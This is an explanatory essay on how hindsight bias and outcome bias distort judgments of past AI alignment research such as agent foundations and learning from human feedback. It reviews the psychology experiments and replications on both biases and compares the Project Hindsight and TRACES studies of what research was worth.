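# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging past alignment research

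## The two biases and the research they distort

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors people make when they judge a past decision and already know its result. Hindsight bias makes the result look easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision look better or worse than it was because the result was good or bad. Psychologists have studied both for decades, largely through medical, legal and historical cases. People can make the same errors about AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and keep doing it as they grow more capable.

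Much of the alignment research of the 2010s began before anyone knew which kind of AI would dominate. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, became the dominant kind. People now often judge the older work by how well it fits these systems, and a common verdict is that it was a waste because AI turned out to be language models.

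Someone who gives that verdict may be showing hindsight bias, supposing that researchers in 2014, for example, should have foreseen language models because those models did arrive. Or they may be showing outcome bias, accepting that nobody could have known but marking the researchers down anyway because their work did not pay off. Correcting one bias does not correct the other. A judge who corrects both may still find fault with the researchers, because a research bet (a choice to spend people, money or years on a line of work whose payoff is uncertain) can be a poor one given the evidence available at the time.

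### What each bias is

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, gives the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter looks back and puts the chance in August at 80% or more. Knowing the result has raised the voter's estimate, even though the voter has learned nothing new about August.

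Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, all of which have counterparts in talk about AI. The lowest is distorted memory, as when a researcher who gave neural networks even odds in 2013 now remembers having been confident in them. The next is the belief that events had to turn out as they did. The highest is the belief that one saw the outcome coming or could have. A person can hold the second belief without the third, and think that language models were bound to win while admitting to having missed it.

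The standard source on outcome bias is Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In their test, the judge is told everything the decider knew, including the probabilities, and then the result. If the judge's rating of the decision still depends on the result, the judge is biased. They also distinguish two ways a result can affect a rating. In hindsight bias, the result changes the judge's estimate of how likely it was, which then changes the rating. In outcome bias, the result affects the rating directly, even with the probabilities fixed. In ordinary life the two effects can add up. Experiments have found both, though FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful replication of a classic hindsight study.

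The difference is easier to see in an example from Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who posts online as So8res. In the comments under *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023), his account of dealings with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Soares described a gambler who bets on 32 at roulette. The ball lands on 23, and the gambler says, "I'm such a fool; I should have bet 23."

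Two terms help to say what is wrong with this. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. On a European wheel, which has 37 pockets, the sensible credence that the ball will land on 32 is 1/37, and it is the same for 23. The expected value of a choice is what it would bring on average: take each possible result, multiply its value by its probability, and add. A winning number pays 35 to 1, so a one-dollar bet on any number has an expected value of

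(1/37 × 35) − (36/37 × 1) = −1/37,

a loss of about 2.7 cents.

Suppose a gambler bets on 32 at roulette and the ball lands on 23. Hindsight bias would make the gambler feel that 23 was due and that a sharper player would have sensed it. A gambler who accepts that every number had the same chance, but still calls 32 a bad choice and 23 a good one, is showing outcome bias. The same bias would have made the bet seem clever if the ball had landed on 32. The bet was a mistake either way, because the game loses money on average.

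Soares suggests that the most useful regret is about the moments when the gambler could have noticed the fault: when a partner was explaining expected value, when the gambler felt some guilt about sneaking out of the house, and when the gambler had a qualm just before the bet. All of these signs were available before the spin, so the gambler can use them next time, unlike the advice to bet on 23.

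Research bets have the same structure as roulette bets, except that no one can read their odds off a wheel. Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder in 2014 can afford one of two projects. The funder gives the first a 10% chance of success and the second a 60% chance. Success would be worth 100 units of whatever the funder cares about for the first project and 10 units for the second. The expected values are 10 and 6, so the first project is the better bet, even though it will fail nine times in ten. When it fails, anyone who judges the choice by its result will call it a mistake. A critic may fairly object that 10% was a careless estimate, but has to argue this from the evidence available in 2014.

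Hindsight also makes people underestimate what it would have taken to be right. *Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay for a general audience, uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs about the seals. But to prevent the disaster without foreknowledge, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which is far more expensive than fixing one seal. Similarly, to be sure of backing work on language models in 2014, a funder who "should have" done so would have had to back every approach to AI that looked about as promising that year.

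### Two lines of alignment research

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. It was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the essayist just cited. The core of the work was also called highly reliable agent design. One of its problems was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who may be unsure about the world but already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine has limited time, so it may not know whether some very large number is prime, even though the answer follows from arithmetic. The problem is to determine what credence the machine should hold in the meantime and how that credence should change as it computes.

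Researchers hoped that answers to such questions would help designers understand advanced AI systems in general, and so avoid many kinds of failure at once. They did not choose problems to match known faults in particular programs. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes that Soares said in 2015 that the guiding question was what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo adds that in a 2018 piece Yudkowsky repeatedly warned readers against drawing direct links from the research to its applications. It is therefore awkward to judge the research by how well it later fit language models, although critics reply that the research assumed machines with explicit beliefs and goals, which neural networks do not obviously have.

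Learning from human feedback started from existing machine-learning systems. It trains an AI system on people's demonstrations or on their judgments of its behaviour. In the usual version, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences. The original system then trains further, by trial and error, to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance what good behaviour is, which is very hard for something like a helpful answer.

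The early experiments used simple behaviours in toy environments. Several papers then applied the method to language models, ending with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. People comparing answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This large practical success has earned the work a reputation for foresight. But as Ngo tells it, three of its leading researchers, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, justified it as a first step towards methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided. Someone who praises the research because chatbots became popular may be rewarding it for a result that was not its main aim, so hindsight and outcome bias can distort praise as well as blame.

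### What researchers could see, and when

The evidence open to a researcher changed a great deal within a decade, so a verdict needs dates.

- 2012: A deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, wins a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Interest in the method spreads quickly.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It combines neural networks with search and with practice against itself, and it does not use language at all.
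- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, a network design first meant for translation. Most later language models use it.
- 2019 and 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-2 and then GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that can attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt.
- 2022: InstructGPT appears in January and ChatGPT on 30 November. The public now meets language models directly.
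- 2024: OpenAI releases o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which learns through trial and error to work through a problem at length before it answers.
- 2026: *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview from early in the year, describes capabilities that are still improving exponentially and AI that has begun to speed up its own development. It finds alignment improving too, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. By December language models are still at the centre of the field, and AI does a growing share of AI research.

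The list above looks like steady progress towards ChatGPT, which is a reason to distrust it. According to Roese and Vohs, a good story makes hindsight bias worse because a coherent chain of causes feels as if it could have had only one outcome. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper that helped to found this research, called this feeling "creeping determinism". He quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who said that historians make an existing order look inevitable by dragging the forces that won into prominence and pushing the ones that lost into the background. The list does the same by leaving out the approaches that failed, which nobody could have identified in 2016.

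Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, the year after the transformer was published. He recalls that the few people there who thought seriously about general AI mostly believed it would need a body, at least a simulated one. One team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia in which agents could hunt and eat each other. He also recalls that the company paid little attention to GPT-2. In 2019 Leike told DeepMind's safety team that general AI might be about six years away, based on an intuition that existing methods would keep improving as they were scaled up. Ngo remembers almost no one there agreeing except Shane Legg, a founder. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had argued at length for a similar view around 2018, in a document he never released. So some people did expect existing methods to lead to rapid progress, but outsiders could not have read Amodei's argument, and many experts who heard Leike's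 were not persuaded.

These are one man's recollections, written years later, when he knew the outcome. But hindsight bias would tend to make the success of language models look more obvious than it was, and his memories go against that tendency, which makes them easier to believe on this point. Memory for dates is unreliable even over short periods. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), the speaker picked reasoning models as the clearest example of what had changed that year, and was shocked that the changes were only twelve months old because they had felt older.

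### What depends on the verdicts

Verdicts on old research matter more when they influence current decisions. Ngo wants people to discuss openly what happened in alignment research and what should have happened, and to let those conversations guide whom they work for, fund and associate with. He also gives verdicts himself, writing, for instance, that events have "vindicated" Christiano's argument that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky had predicted.

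People who trust a researcher because of correct forecasts tend to extend that trust to the researcher's other work and employer. According to Ngo, people took the success of Christiano's forecasts as evidence for the research directions and overall strategy of OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. A correct forecast about the speed of progress is some evidence of good judgment about AI, but much weaker evidence that a particular company has a sound plan. If people also see the forecast as more obvious or more brilliant than it was, that error carries over into their judgment of the plan.

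Roese and Vohs draw a distinction that matters for funding. Using later knowledge to plan is proper, but using it to judge someone who did not have it is a source of error. A funder in 2026 can stop paying for a line of research because of what people have learned from language models, and still consider the 2014 grant a good decision. Funders who confuse the two judgments may turn away capable researchers whose reasonable bets failed and keep backing people whose careless bets succeeded.

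Newcomers get these verdicts as career advice, usually in a short form such as "work on the systems that exist". That may be good advice, but Yudkowsky warns that people who judge in hindsight learn overly specific lessons, such as banning box-cutters from aircraft cabins after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A student who hears only that language models won out over theory has learned just the outcome. To choose a research topic now, the student needs to know how people in 2014 weighed their options, and whether they could have done so better with the information they had.

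## How large the biases are in experiments

Psychologists measure hindsight bias mainly by comparing people who know how a story ended with people who do not, or by asking people to recall forecasts they wrote down before an event. On average, knowing the result shifts these judgments modestly. Some experiments on outcome bias show much larger effects.

### Groups that learn different endings

Fischhoff's 1975 experiments used short accounts of events that his students in Israel were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their raids, and the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The account stopped before the war ended, and the students saw four possible outcomes.

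One group read the account alone. Each of four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as fact, so three of those groups believed something false. (The British won.) All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, going by the account. These are the averages for one set of students, with 20 in each group:

| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this ending | Rise in percentage points |
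|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff ran the same test on a near-riot in Atlanta and on two psychotherapy cases, and repeated some of the tests with other students. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more probable when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had learned an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

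A rise of 10 percentage points means more for an unlikely event than for a likely one, so Fischhoff also measured the effect in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Learning the ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, which would turn 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, or 33%. The odds rose most for the endings that had seemed least likely. If the same holds for AI, the people who thought in 2014 that language models were unlikely to succeed have since changed their view of what was likely in 2014 the most.

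Some of this rise could be sensible, since news that the Gurkhas won is evidence that they were stronger than they looked. Two further experiments addressed this possibility. Fischhoff gave 80 new students the accounts with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average rise was still 9.2 points. He then asked another class to guess the probabilities given by students who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it, on average, than classmates who had not read one. This last task is the most like judging a funder's decision in 2014, because the judge has to work out how things looked to someone else who did not know the result.

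Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no ending rated the relevance of this sentence at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 among those who believed that the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Students told to ignore the ending showed the same pattern, and thought they would have seen all along how important or unimportant the sentence was. Someone reading a 2014 research agenda today faces the same difficulty, because some passages now look like obvious warnings and others like distractions.

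### Recalling one's own forecast

The other method uses forecasts that people made before the event. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) asked students in early 1972 for the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. The students did not know that there would be a memory test. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to write down the probabilities they had originally given or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given. The students also marked which events they believed had happened.

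A common way to express the shift in memory is as a share of the distance between the original forecast and the outcome:

shift = (recalled − original) / (outcome − original).

The outcome counts as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it did not. Suppose someone gave an event a 20% chance, the event happened, and the person now remembers having said 44%. The shift is (44 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 24/80 = 0.3, so the remembered forecast has moved three tenths of the way to the outcome. A value of 0 means accurate recall, and 1 means that the person remembers having been certain of the outcome. The same formula works for events that did not happen. A forecast of 20% recalled as 15% gives (15 − 20) / (0 − 20) = 0.25.

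The measure exaggerates small memory errors when the original forecast was already close to the outcome. If someone forecast 95%, the event happened, and they later recall having said 90%, the shift is −1, even though their memory is off by only five points. Roese and Vohs define hindsight bias as the plain difference between the two estimates, which avoids this problem but doesn't account for how far the estimate could have moved.

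About three quarters of the students in the Nixon study tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. On these lines, a student who had said 20% would remember saying about 61% if they believed the event had happened, and about 20%, the correct figure, if they believed it had not. A student who had said 80% would remember about 84% if they believed the event had happened and 57% if they believed it had not. So the students remembered their forecasts fairly accurately when these had matched what they believed happened, but were badly off otherwise. Random memory errors would produce some of this, because they pull extreme numbers towards the middle,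 but they would not depend on what the students thought had happened.

People who remember their failed forecasts as half-right have less reason to change how they forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth noted that little about the trips had surprised the students, judging by what the students remembered.

The bias for events that had happened appeared in 67% of the students tested after two weeks and 84% of those tested after three to six months. This is weak evidence that the bias keeps growing with time. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and for events that had not happened the trend was in the opposite direction. Only 53% of the original students were in class for the second questionnaire, and others answered by post.

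### The average over many studies

Psychologists have run enough of these experiments since the 1970s to average the results, which are commonly reported as Cohen's d or the correlation r. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. With a d of 0.4, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 66% of people who don't. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

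*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average r of .17, which it called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of .39. The two results are close, because an r of .17 converts to a d of about .35 for groups of equal size.

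A small average shift can still change the decision of someone close to a threshold. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people might decide differently because of hindsight bias. Their estimates ranged from 0% to an upper end somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about.

Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Judgments of past research concern real events that people care about, so for both reasons the overall average may overstate the bias in those judgments.

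Replications of the founding experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an average d of 0.60 with 890 participants. *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, following a plan published in advance, and found no reliable difference between people who knew an ending and people who did not. Pooling all its comparisons gave a d of 0.12, which means that the average person who knows the ending gives a higher estimate than only about 55% of those who do not.

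Seda and colleagues concluded that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly. That may be right for this design, but the design has to split participants among several groups, and comparing two small groups can easily miss a modest effect. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto also studied depressive symptoms and reported the result in very similar words, so the two failures may rest on the same data and should probably not count as independent evidence.

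Evidence for hindsight bias comes from more than one experimental design. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the work that followed his paper, describes evidence from a wide variety of laboratory and real-world settings, and the use of the concept in studies of medical diagnosis, patents and legal judgments. Fischhoff is not a neutral reviewer, but the meta-analyses support the same conclusion. Together, this evidence suggests that the bias exists and is usually modest, and that its size in any particular setting is hard to predict.

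### Why knowing the result changes the judgment

Fischhoff thought that people fit a result into what they already know about the event and afterwards cannot easily separate it out. He compared looking back to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. He also suggested that people may start from a probability of 100%, because the event did happen, and then adjust down too little.

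Later psychologists have tried to match different causes to the three levels of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs trace the lowest level, distorted memory, mainly to failures of recall and to "knowledge updating", in which learning a result strengthens the memories that agree with it, while memories that disagree remain less prominent. In one experiment they describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen thought mostly of things that fitted the result they had heard.

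Knowledge updating is usually useful, which may be why it is hard to switch off. Groß and colleagues reported in 2023 that recall can shift even when people learn only related facts and never see the answer to the original question. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with a different procedure in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, a conceptual replication. If recall shifts in this way, ten years of reading about neural networks could change a researcher's memory of a 2014 forecast, even if no single event showed the researcher that the forecast was wrong.

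An outcome comes to feel inevitable mostly because people can explain it. According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising event can produce more hindsight bias than an expected one, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Many AI researchers did not expect language models to do so well, and people can now explain this simply by saying that the models and their training became much larger. The success of language models should therefore come to feel inevitable. Roese and Vohs also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can imagine many causes leading to many futures, but when they look back they connect the one result to a few causes.

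People's feeling that they foresaw the result depends more on how they see themselves. Roese and Vohs point to self-esteem and a wish to feel in control. They also point to how easily an explanation comes to mind, because people can mistake that ease for a sign that the event was easy to predict. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much motives matter. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern of results in their studies pointed to ordinary thinking and memory as the main cause.

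Researchers measure the three levels differently. For memory, they compare a recalled forecast with the written one. For inevitability, they may ask whether people agree that no other outcome was possible. For foreseeability, they may ask whether the result was easy to predict. Researchers can find bias at one level but not another in experiments, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence for this sparse. A critic with an accurate record of an old forecast may therefore still feel that the outcome was inevitable.

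### Rating the same decision after success and failure

The best-known test of outcome bias, from Baron and Hershey, uses a story about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other.

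Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student saw both versions, at different points in a list of 15 cases, and many later said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. This probably reduced the measured effect. Across all the matched pairs of cases, successful decisions still scored 0.70 points higher than unsuccessful ones.

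*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story.

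Some of that difference may not be bias. The story gives only the operation's general death rate, so a reader could suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something about that patient. This would explain why failure lowered the ratings of physicians' decisions more than those of patients' decisions, since patients had less expert knowledge to ignore. To rule out such suspicions, Baron and Hershey told students in a later experiment that the physician who made the decision would not perform the operation and knew nothing relevant that the students didn't. They also excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. Successful decisions still scored higher, but by only 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, about a quarter of the typical spread in ratings. The students again saw both versions, which may have reduced the effect, so the size of the pure bias probably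 lies between these results.

Believing that outcomes should not count does little to prevent outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account. Among the 44 who said they should not, successful decisions still scored higher (d = 0.64), though with only 44 people the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.21 to 1.08. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, four students said they had not considered the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

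The number 44 means that very few of the participants thought outcomes were irrelevant. When asked whether outcomes should count, they gave an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). By contrast, seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in their first 1988 experiment said that outcomes should not count. Many people who judge research by its results may be applying a rule they believe in, and they would need an argument against that rule before they had reason to correct for the influence of outcomes.

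One of Baron and Hershey's other experiments is closer to decisions about research funding. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, though he received $200 either way. A funder can likewise lose credit when a project that someone else supported does well, even if the funder's own project delivered what it promised.

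The other experiment was about trust. Students imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. One deck was half red and half black, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions of the story, the partner chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. A red first card made the unknown deck the better choice and a black one made it the worse choice, so switching was wrong for the partner who won the first draw and right for the partner who lost it.

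The students judged their partner by whether the partner won or lost money. After the partner won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest did not change their minds. People who decide which researchers to trust by counting successes may make the same mistake, especially if they do not look at how each choice was made.

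### Judging studies by their results

The experiments so far use wars, operations and card games, but a few others use scientific research. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff studied how learning the result of a study affects people's judgments of it. According to FORRT's atlas entry for their paper, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues repeated its first experiment with 608 people and again found hindsight bias, with an average d of 0.40. Hindsight bias therefore also affects judgments of scientific results, at about its usual size.

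Expert reviewers also rate the same methods differently depending on the results. In 2008 and 2009, reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of an invented paper about a clinical trial, identical except that the treatment made a difference in one and not in the other. Of the 238 reviewers, 210 sent back a report. Among these, 97.3% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other. Reviewers rated the identical methods 8.24 on average in the positive version and 7.53 in the version that found no difference.

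The paper also contained deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 of them in the positive version and 0.85 in the other version. Knowing the result apparently affected how hard reviewers looked for errors and how they scored what they found. Readers may also examine the reasoning behind an unsuccessful line of alignment research more closely, and then conclude from the faults they find that it was always weaker than its successful rivals.

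Economists show a similar tendency. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, described invented studies to 480 researchers from leading economics departments. In one study, an $8,000 grant to poor students raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 in the other. The smaller effect was a null result, meaning it was too close to zero to be statistically significant. Both versions had the same study size and the same precision.

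The economists thought studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to appear in a given journal. This could be an accurate prediction about journals, but they also rated the quality of these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower, which is close to the average effect in the hindsight experiments. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers thought the null results were less precise, although they had figures showing that the precision was the same.

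Chopra and colleagues also told some of the economists what specialists had predicted. The penalty for a null result grew when specialists had predicted a large effect, lowering the estimated chance of publication by a further 6.3 percentage points, but it did not shrink when they had predicted no effect. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, so the exact numbers may not hold for the whole profession. The comparison is sound because the study randomly assigned which result each participant read.

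### From a single study to a decade of research

None of these experiments asked experts to judge a decade of research. The reviewers and economists come closest, but they judged one study at a time, with a description of its methods in front of them. Someone who judges agent foundations has to consider many projects by different people, who often never wrote down their reasons. The outcome is also less clear than whether a patient lived or died, because people still disagree about what the research achieved and whether it is finished.

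Fischhoff could measure the effect of knowing an outcome because some of his students did not know it. That comparison is no longer possible for AI, because everyone qualified to judge alignment research knows that language models succeeded. The Nixon study also asked people to recall predictions they had made less than a year earlier, whereas people now try to remember what they thought about AI in 2014.

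It is unclear whether expertise reduces these biases. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that senior doctors show less outcome bias, but Chopra and colleagues found that journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did. Experts in a small field also judge people they know, and sometimes themselves, and Baron and Hershey did not test how people rate their own decisions.

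In the bypass story, the reader knows that the risk of death was 8%. Someone judging a research programme also has to estimate the odds, so both biases can affect the verdict. The experiments give good reason to expect that failed research will look worse than it was and successful research better, but they do not show how large a correction to make.

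## Choosing the question and the dates

Readers of the bypass story knew which decision they were rating and when its outcome was final. People who call a decade of alignment research misguided often haven't settled which decision they are judging or when its outcome counts as final. They may mean that the researchers' claims were false, that nobody used the work, that the work was a poor choice at the time, or that the researchers kept at it too long. Each criticism needs different evidence, so two people who seem to disagree about the research may be answering different questions.

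### Four questions about the same research

- Were its claims true? A proof may contain a gap, an experiment may fail to replicate, and a forecast may turn out wrong.
- Did it prove useful? The answer depends on what happened afterwards, so a judge has to use later knowledge here.
- Was it a good research bet at the decision date, the date on which someone made the choice under judgment? Only evidence available by then counts.
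- Did the researchers change course soon enough when new evidence came?

Suppose that in 2015 three mathematicians start work on AI systems that plan by searching through possible moves. They correctly prove that such a system will not resist being switched off if it stores its goals in one place where its designers can read them. This assumption looks plausible in 2015 and the project is cheap, so it is a reasonable bet. But the systems that companies go on to build do not store goals this way, and the work turns out to be useless. The mathematicians are too slow to leave it. By 2020 they know that the assumption fails for the most important new systems, but they spend four more years extending the theorem without explaining why it still matters.

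Anyone judging whether research was useful has to specify the purpose it was meant to serve. RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011) describes a study that looked at 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke 15 to 20 years after they were awarded. Over that period, clinical research had more effect on society than basic research did, but less effect on other academic work. A funder who wanted better treatments could therefore disagree with one who wanted new science about whether the same grant had succeeded. Similarly, agent foundations research could have helped other theorists without helping anyone who trains language models.

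Published work is a poor guide to whether people changed course in time, because they can change their minds before they change what they work on. One researcher who joined the field in late 2017 saw alignment as constructing the right goal for an AI system. They had moved away from that view by late 2018 but continued some projects with related motivations, partly from a habit of finishing things and partly because of a PhD thesis. Someone judging only by the papers' dates would think the researcher had learned more slowly.

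### The decision date

A ten-year programme has many decision dates, because researchers and funders choose again whenever they renew a grant, hire someone or start a new project. The choice to begin agent foundations in 2014 and the choice to continue it in 2021 need to be judged separately, because nobody had published the transformer in 2014, and by 2021 GPT-3 was a year old.

The invented funder of 2014 shows how the two verdicts can differ. The funder preferred a project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value to one with a 60% chance of producing 10. Suppose that by 2021 the funder has seen evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the first project is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. The odds of success were 1 to 9, and they now fall to a third of that:

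1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27.

Odds of 1 to 27 are a probability of 1/28, or about 3.6%, so the first project is now worth 3.6 units on average. If the second is still available on its old terms, it is worth 6, so the funder should switch to it in 2021, even though it was right to start the first in 2014. Renewing the first project could still be right if seven years of work had made it very cheap to finish, so a critic who says that people should have stopped also has to estimate what stopping would have saved.

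The same problem arises with real grants. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly in the hope of influencing its approach to safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder's work, joined OpenAI's board and left in 2021 because of a conflict of interest. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Some critics now call the grant an obvious mistake. Others think it may have been sound and that the real mistake came later, when people concerned about safety did too little to keep their board seats. To choose between these views, a judge has to assess the grant on what people knew in 2017 and each later decision on what people knew when it was made.

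The case also shows how much the judgment depends on the end date chosen for assessing the result. For a few days in November 2023, it seemed quite possible that Altman would not return. Anyone who judged the grant that weekend might have concluded that it had bought a great deal of influence.

### Two studies of what research was worth

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from its research spending, about $10 billion since 1945. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report of the resulting study. Teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and looked for technology that earlier equipment had lacked. They traced each advance back to research "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it, and found 710 of them.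 The teams had about three months for each system and looked only at research done after the Second World War.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, published its best-known figures in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, research done to extend knowledge rather than to meet a particular need.

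Supporters of basic research objected that the study had not looked back far enough. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas. It followed some of these origins back to the 1850s. It traced ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895 to their commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events across all five innovations were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use.

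| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers traced | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | 5 new civilian technologies |
| How far back they looked | To 1945, or about 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| Where they stopped | After development of the system had begun | When the innovation first appeared |
| Share of events from basic research | 0.3% | About 70% |
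| Who paid for the study | A department that wanted better weapons | An agency that funds basic research |

When researchers look further back, they give old work more time to become useful. In Project Hindsight, a discovery made in 1950 had at most about 15 years to be used in a weapon, while in TRACES, the crystal chemistry of 1895 had more than 50 years to be used in a computer.

This difference explains some of the disagreement. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at a particular application. A 20-year limit would therefore have removed far more basic research than applied. But it would not have brought the TRACES figure close to 0.3%. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year limit would leave 30% of those, or 21. Even if all the other 30 events survived, basic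 research would account for 21 of 51 events, or 41%.

The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the studies. A new version of a missile mostly needs better engineering, while the first video recorder depends more directly on science. Hindsight's teams also counted only what was new since the older equipment, so they gave no credit to science that both versions relied on. They counted the transistor the same as a minor improvement. In TRACES, each team had wide discretion in classifying its own events. Both sponsors had an interest in the outcome, and each study's findings suited its sponsor.

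Carelessness is a less likely explanation, at least for Hindsight. Two of its teams separately traced the development of the same torpedo. One investigated almost 40% more events than the other, but both found much the same pattern of funders, research organisations and costs. The method seems to have produced fairly consistent results on a narrow question.

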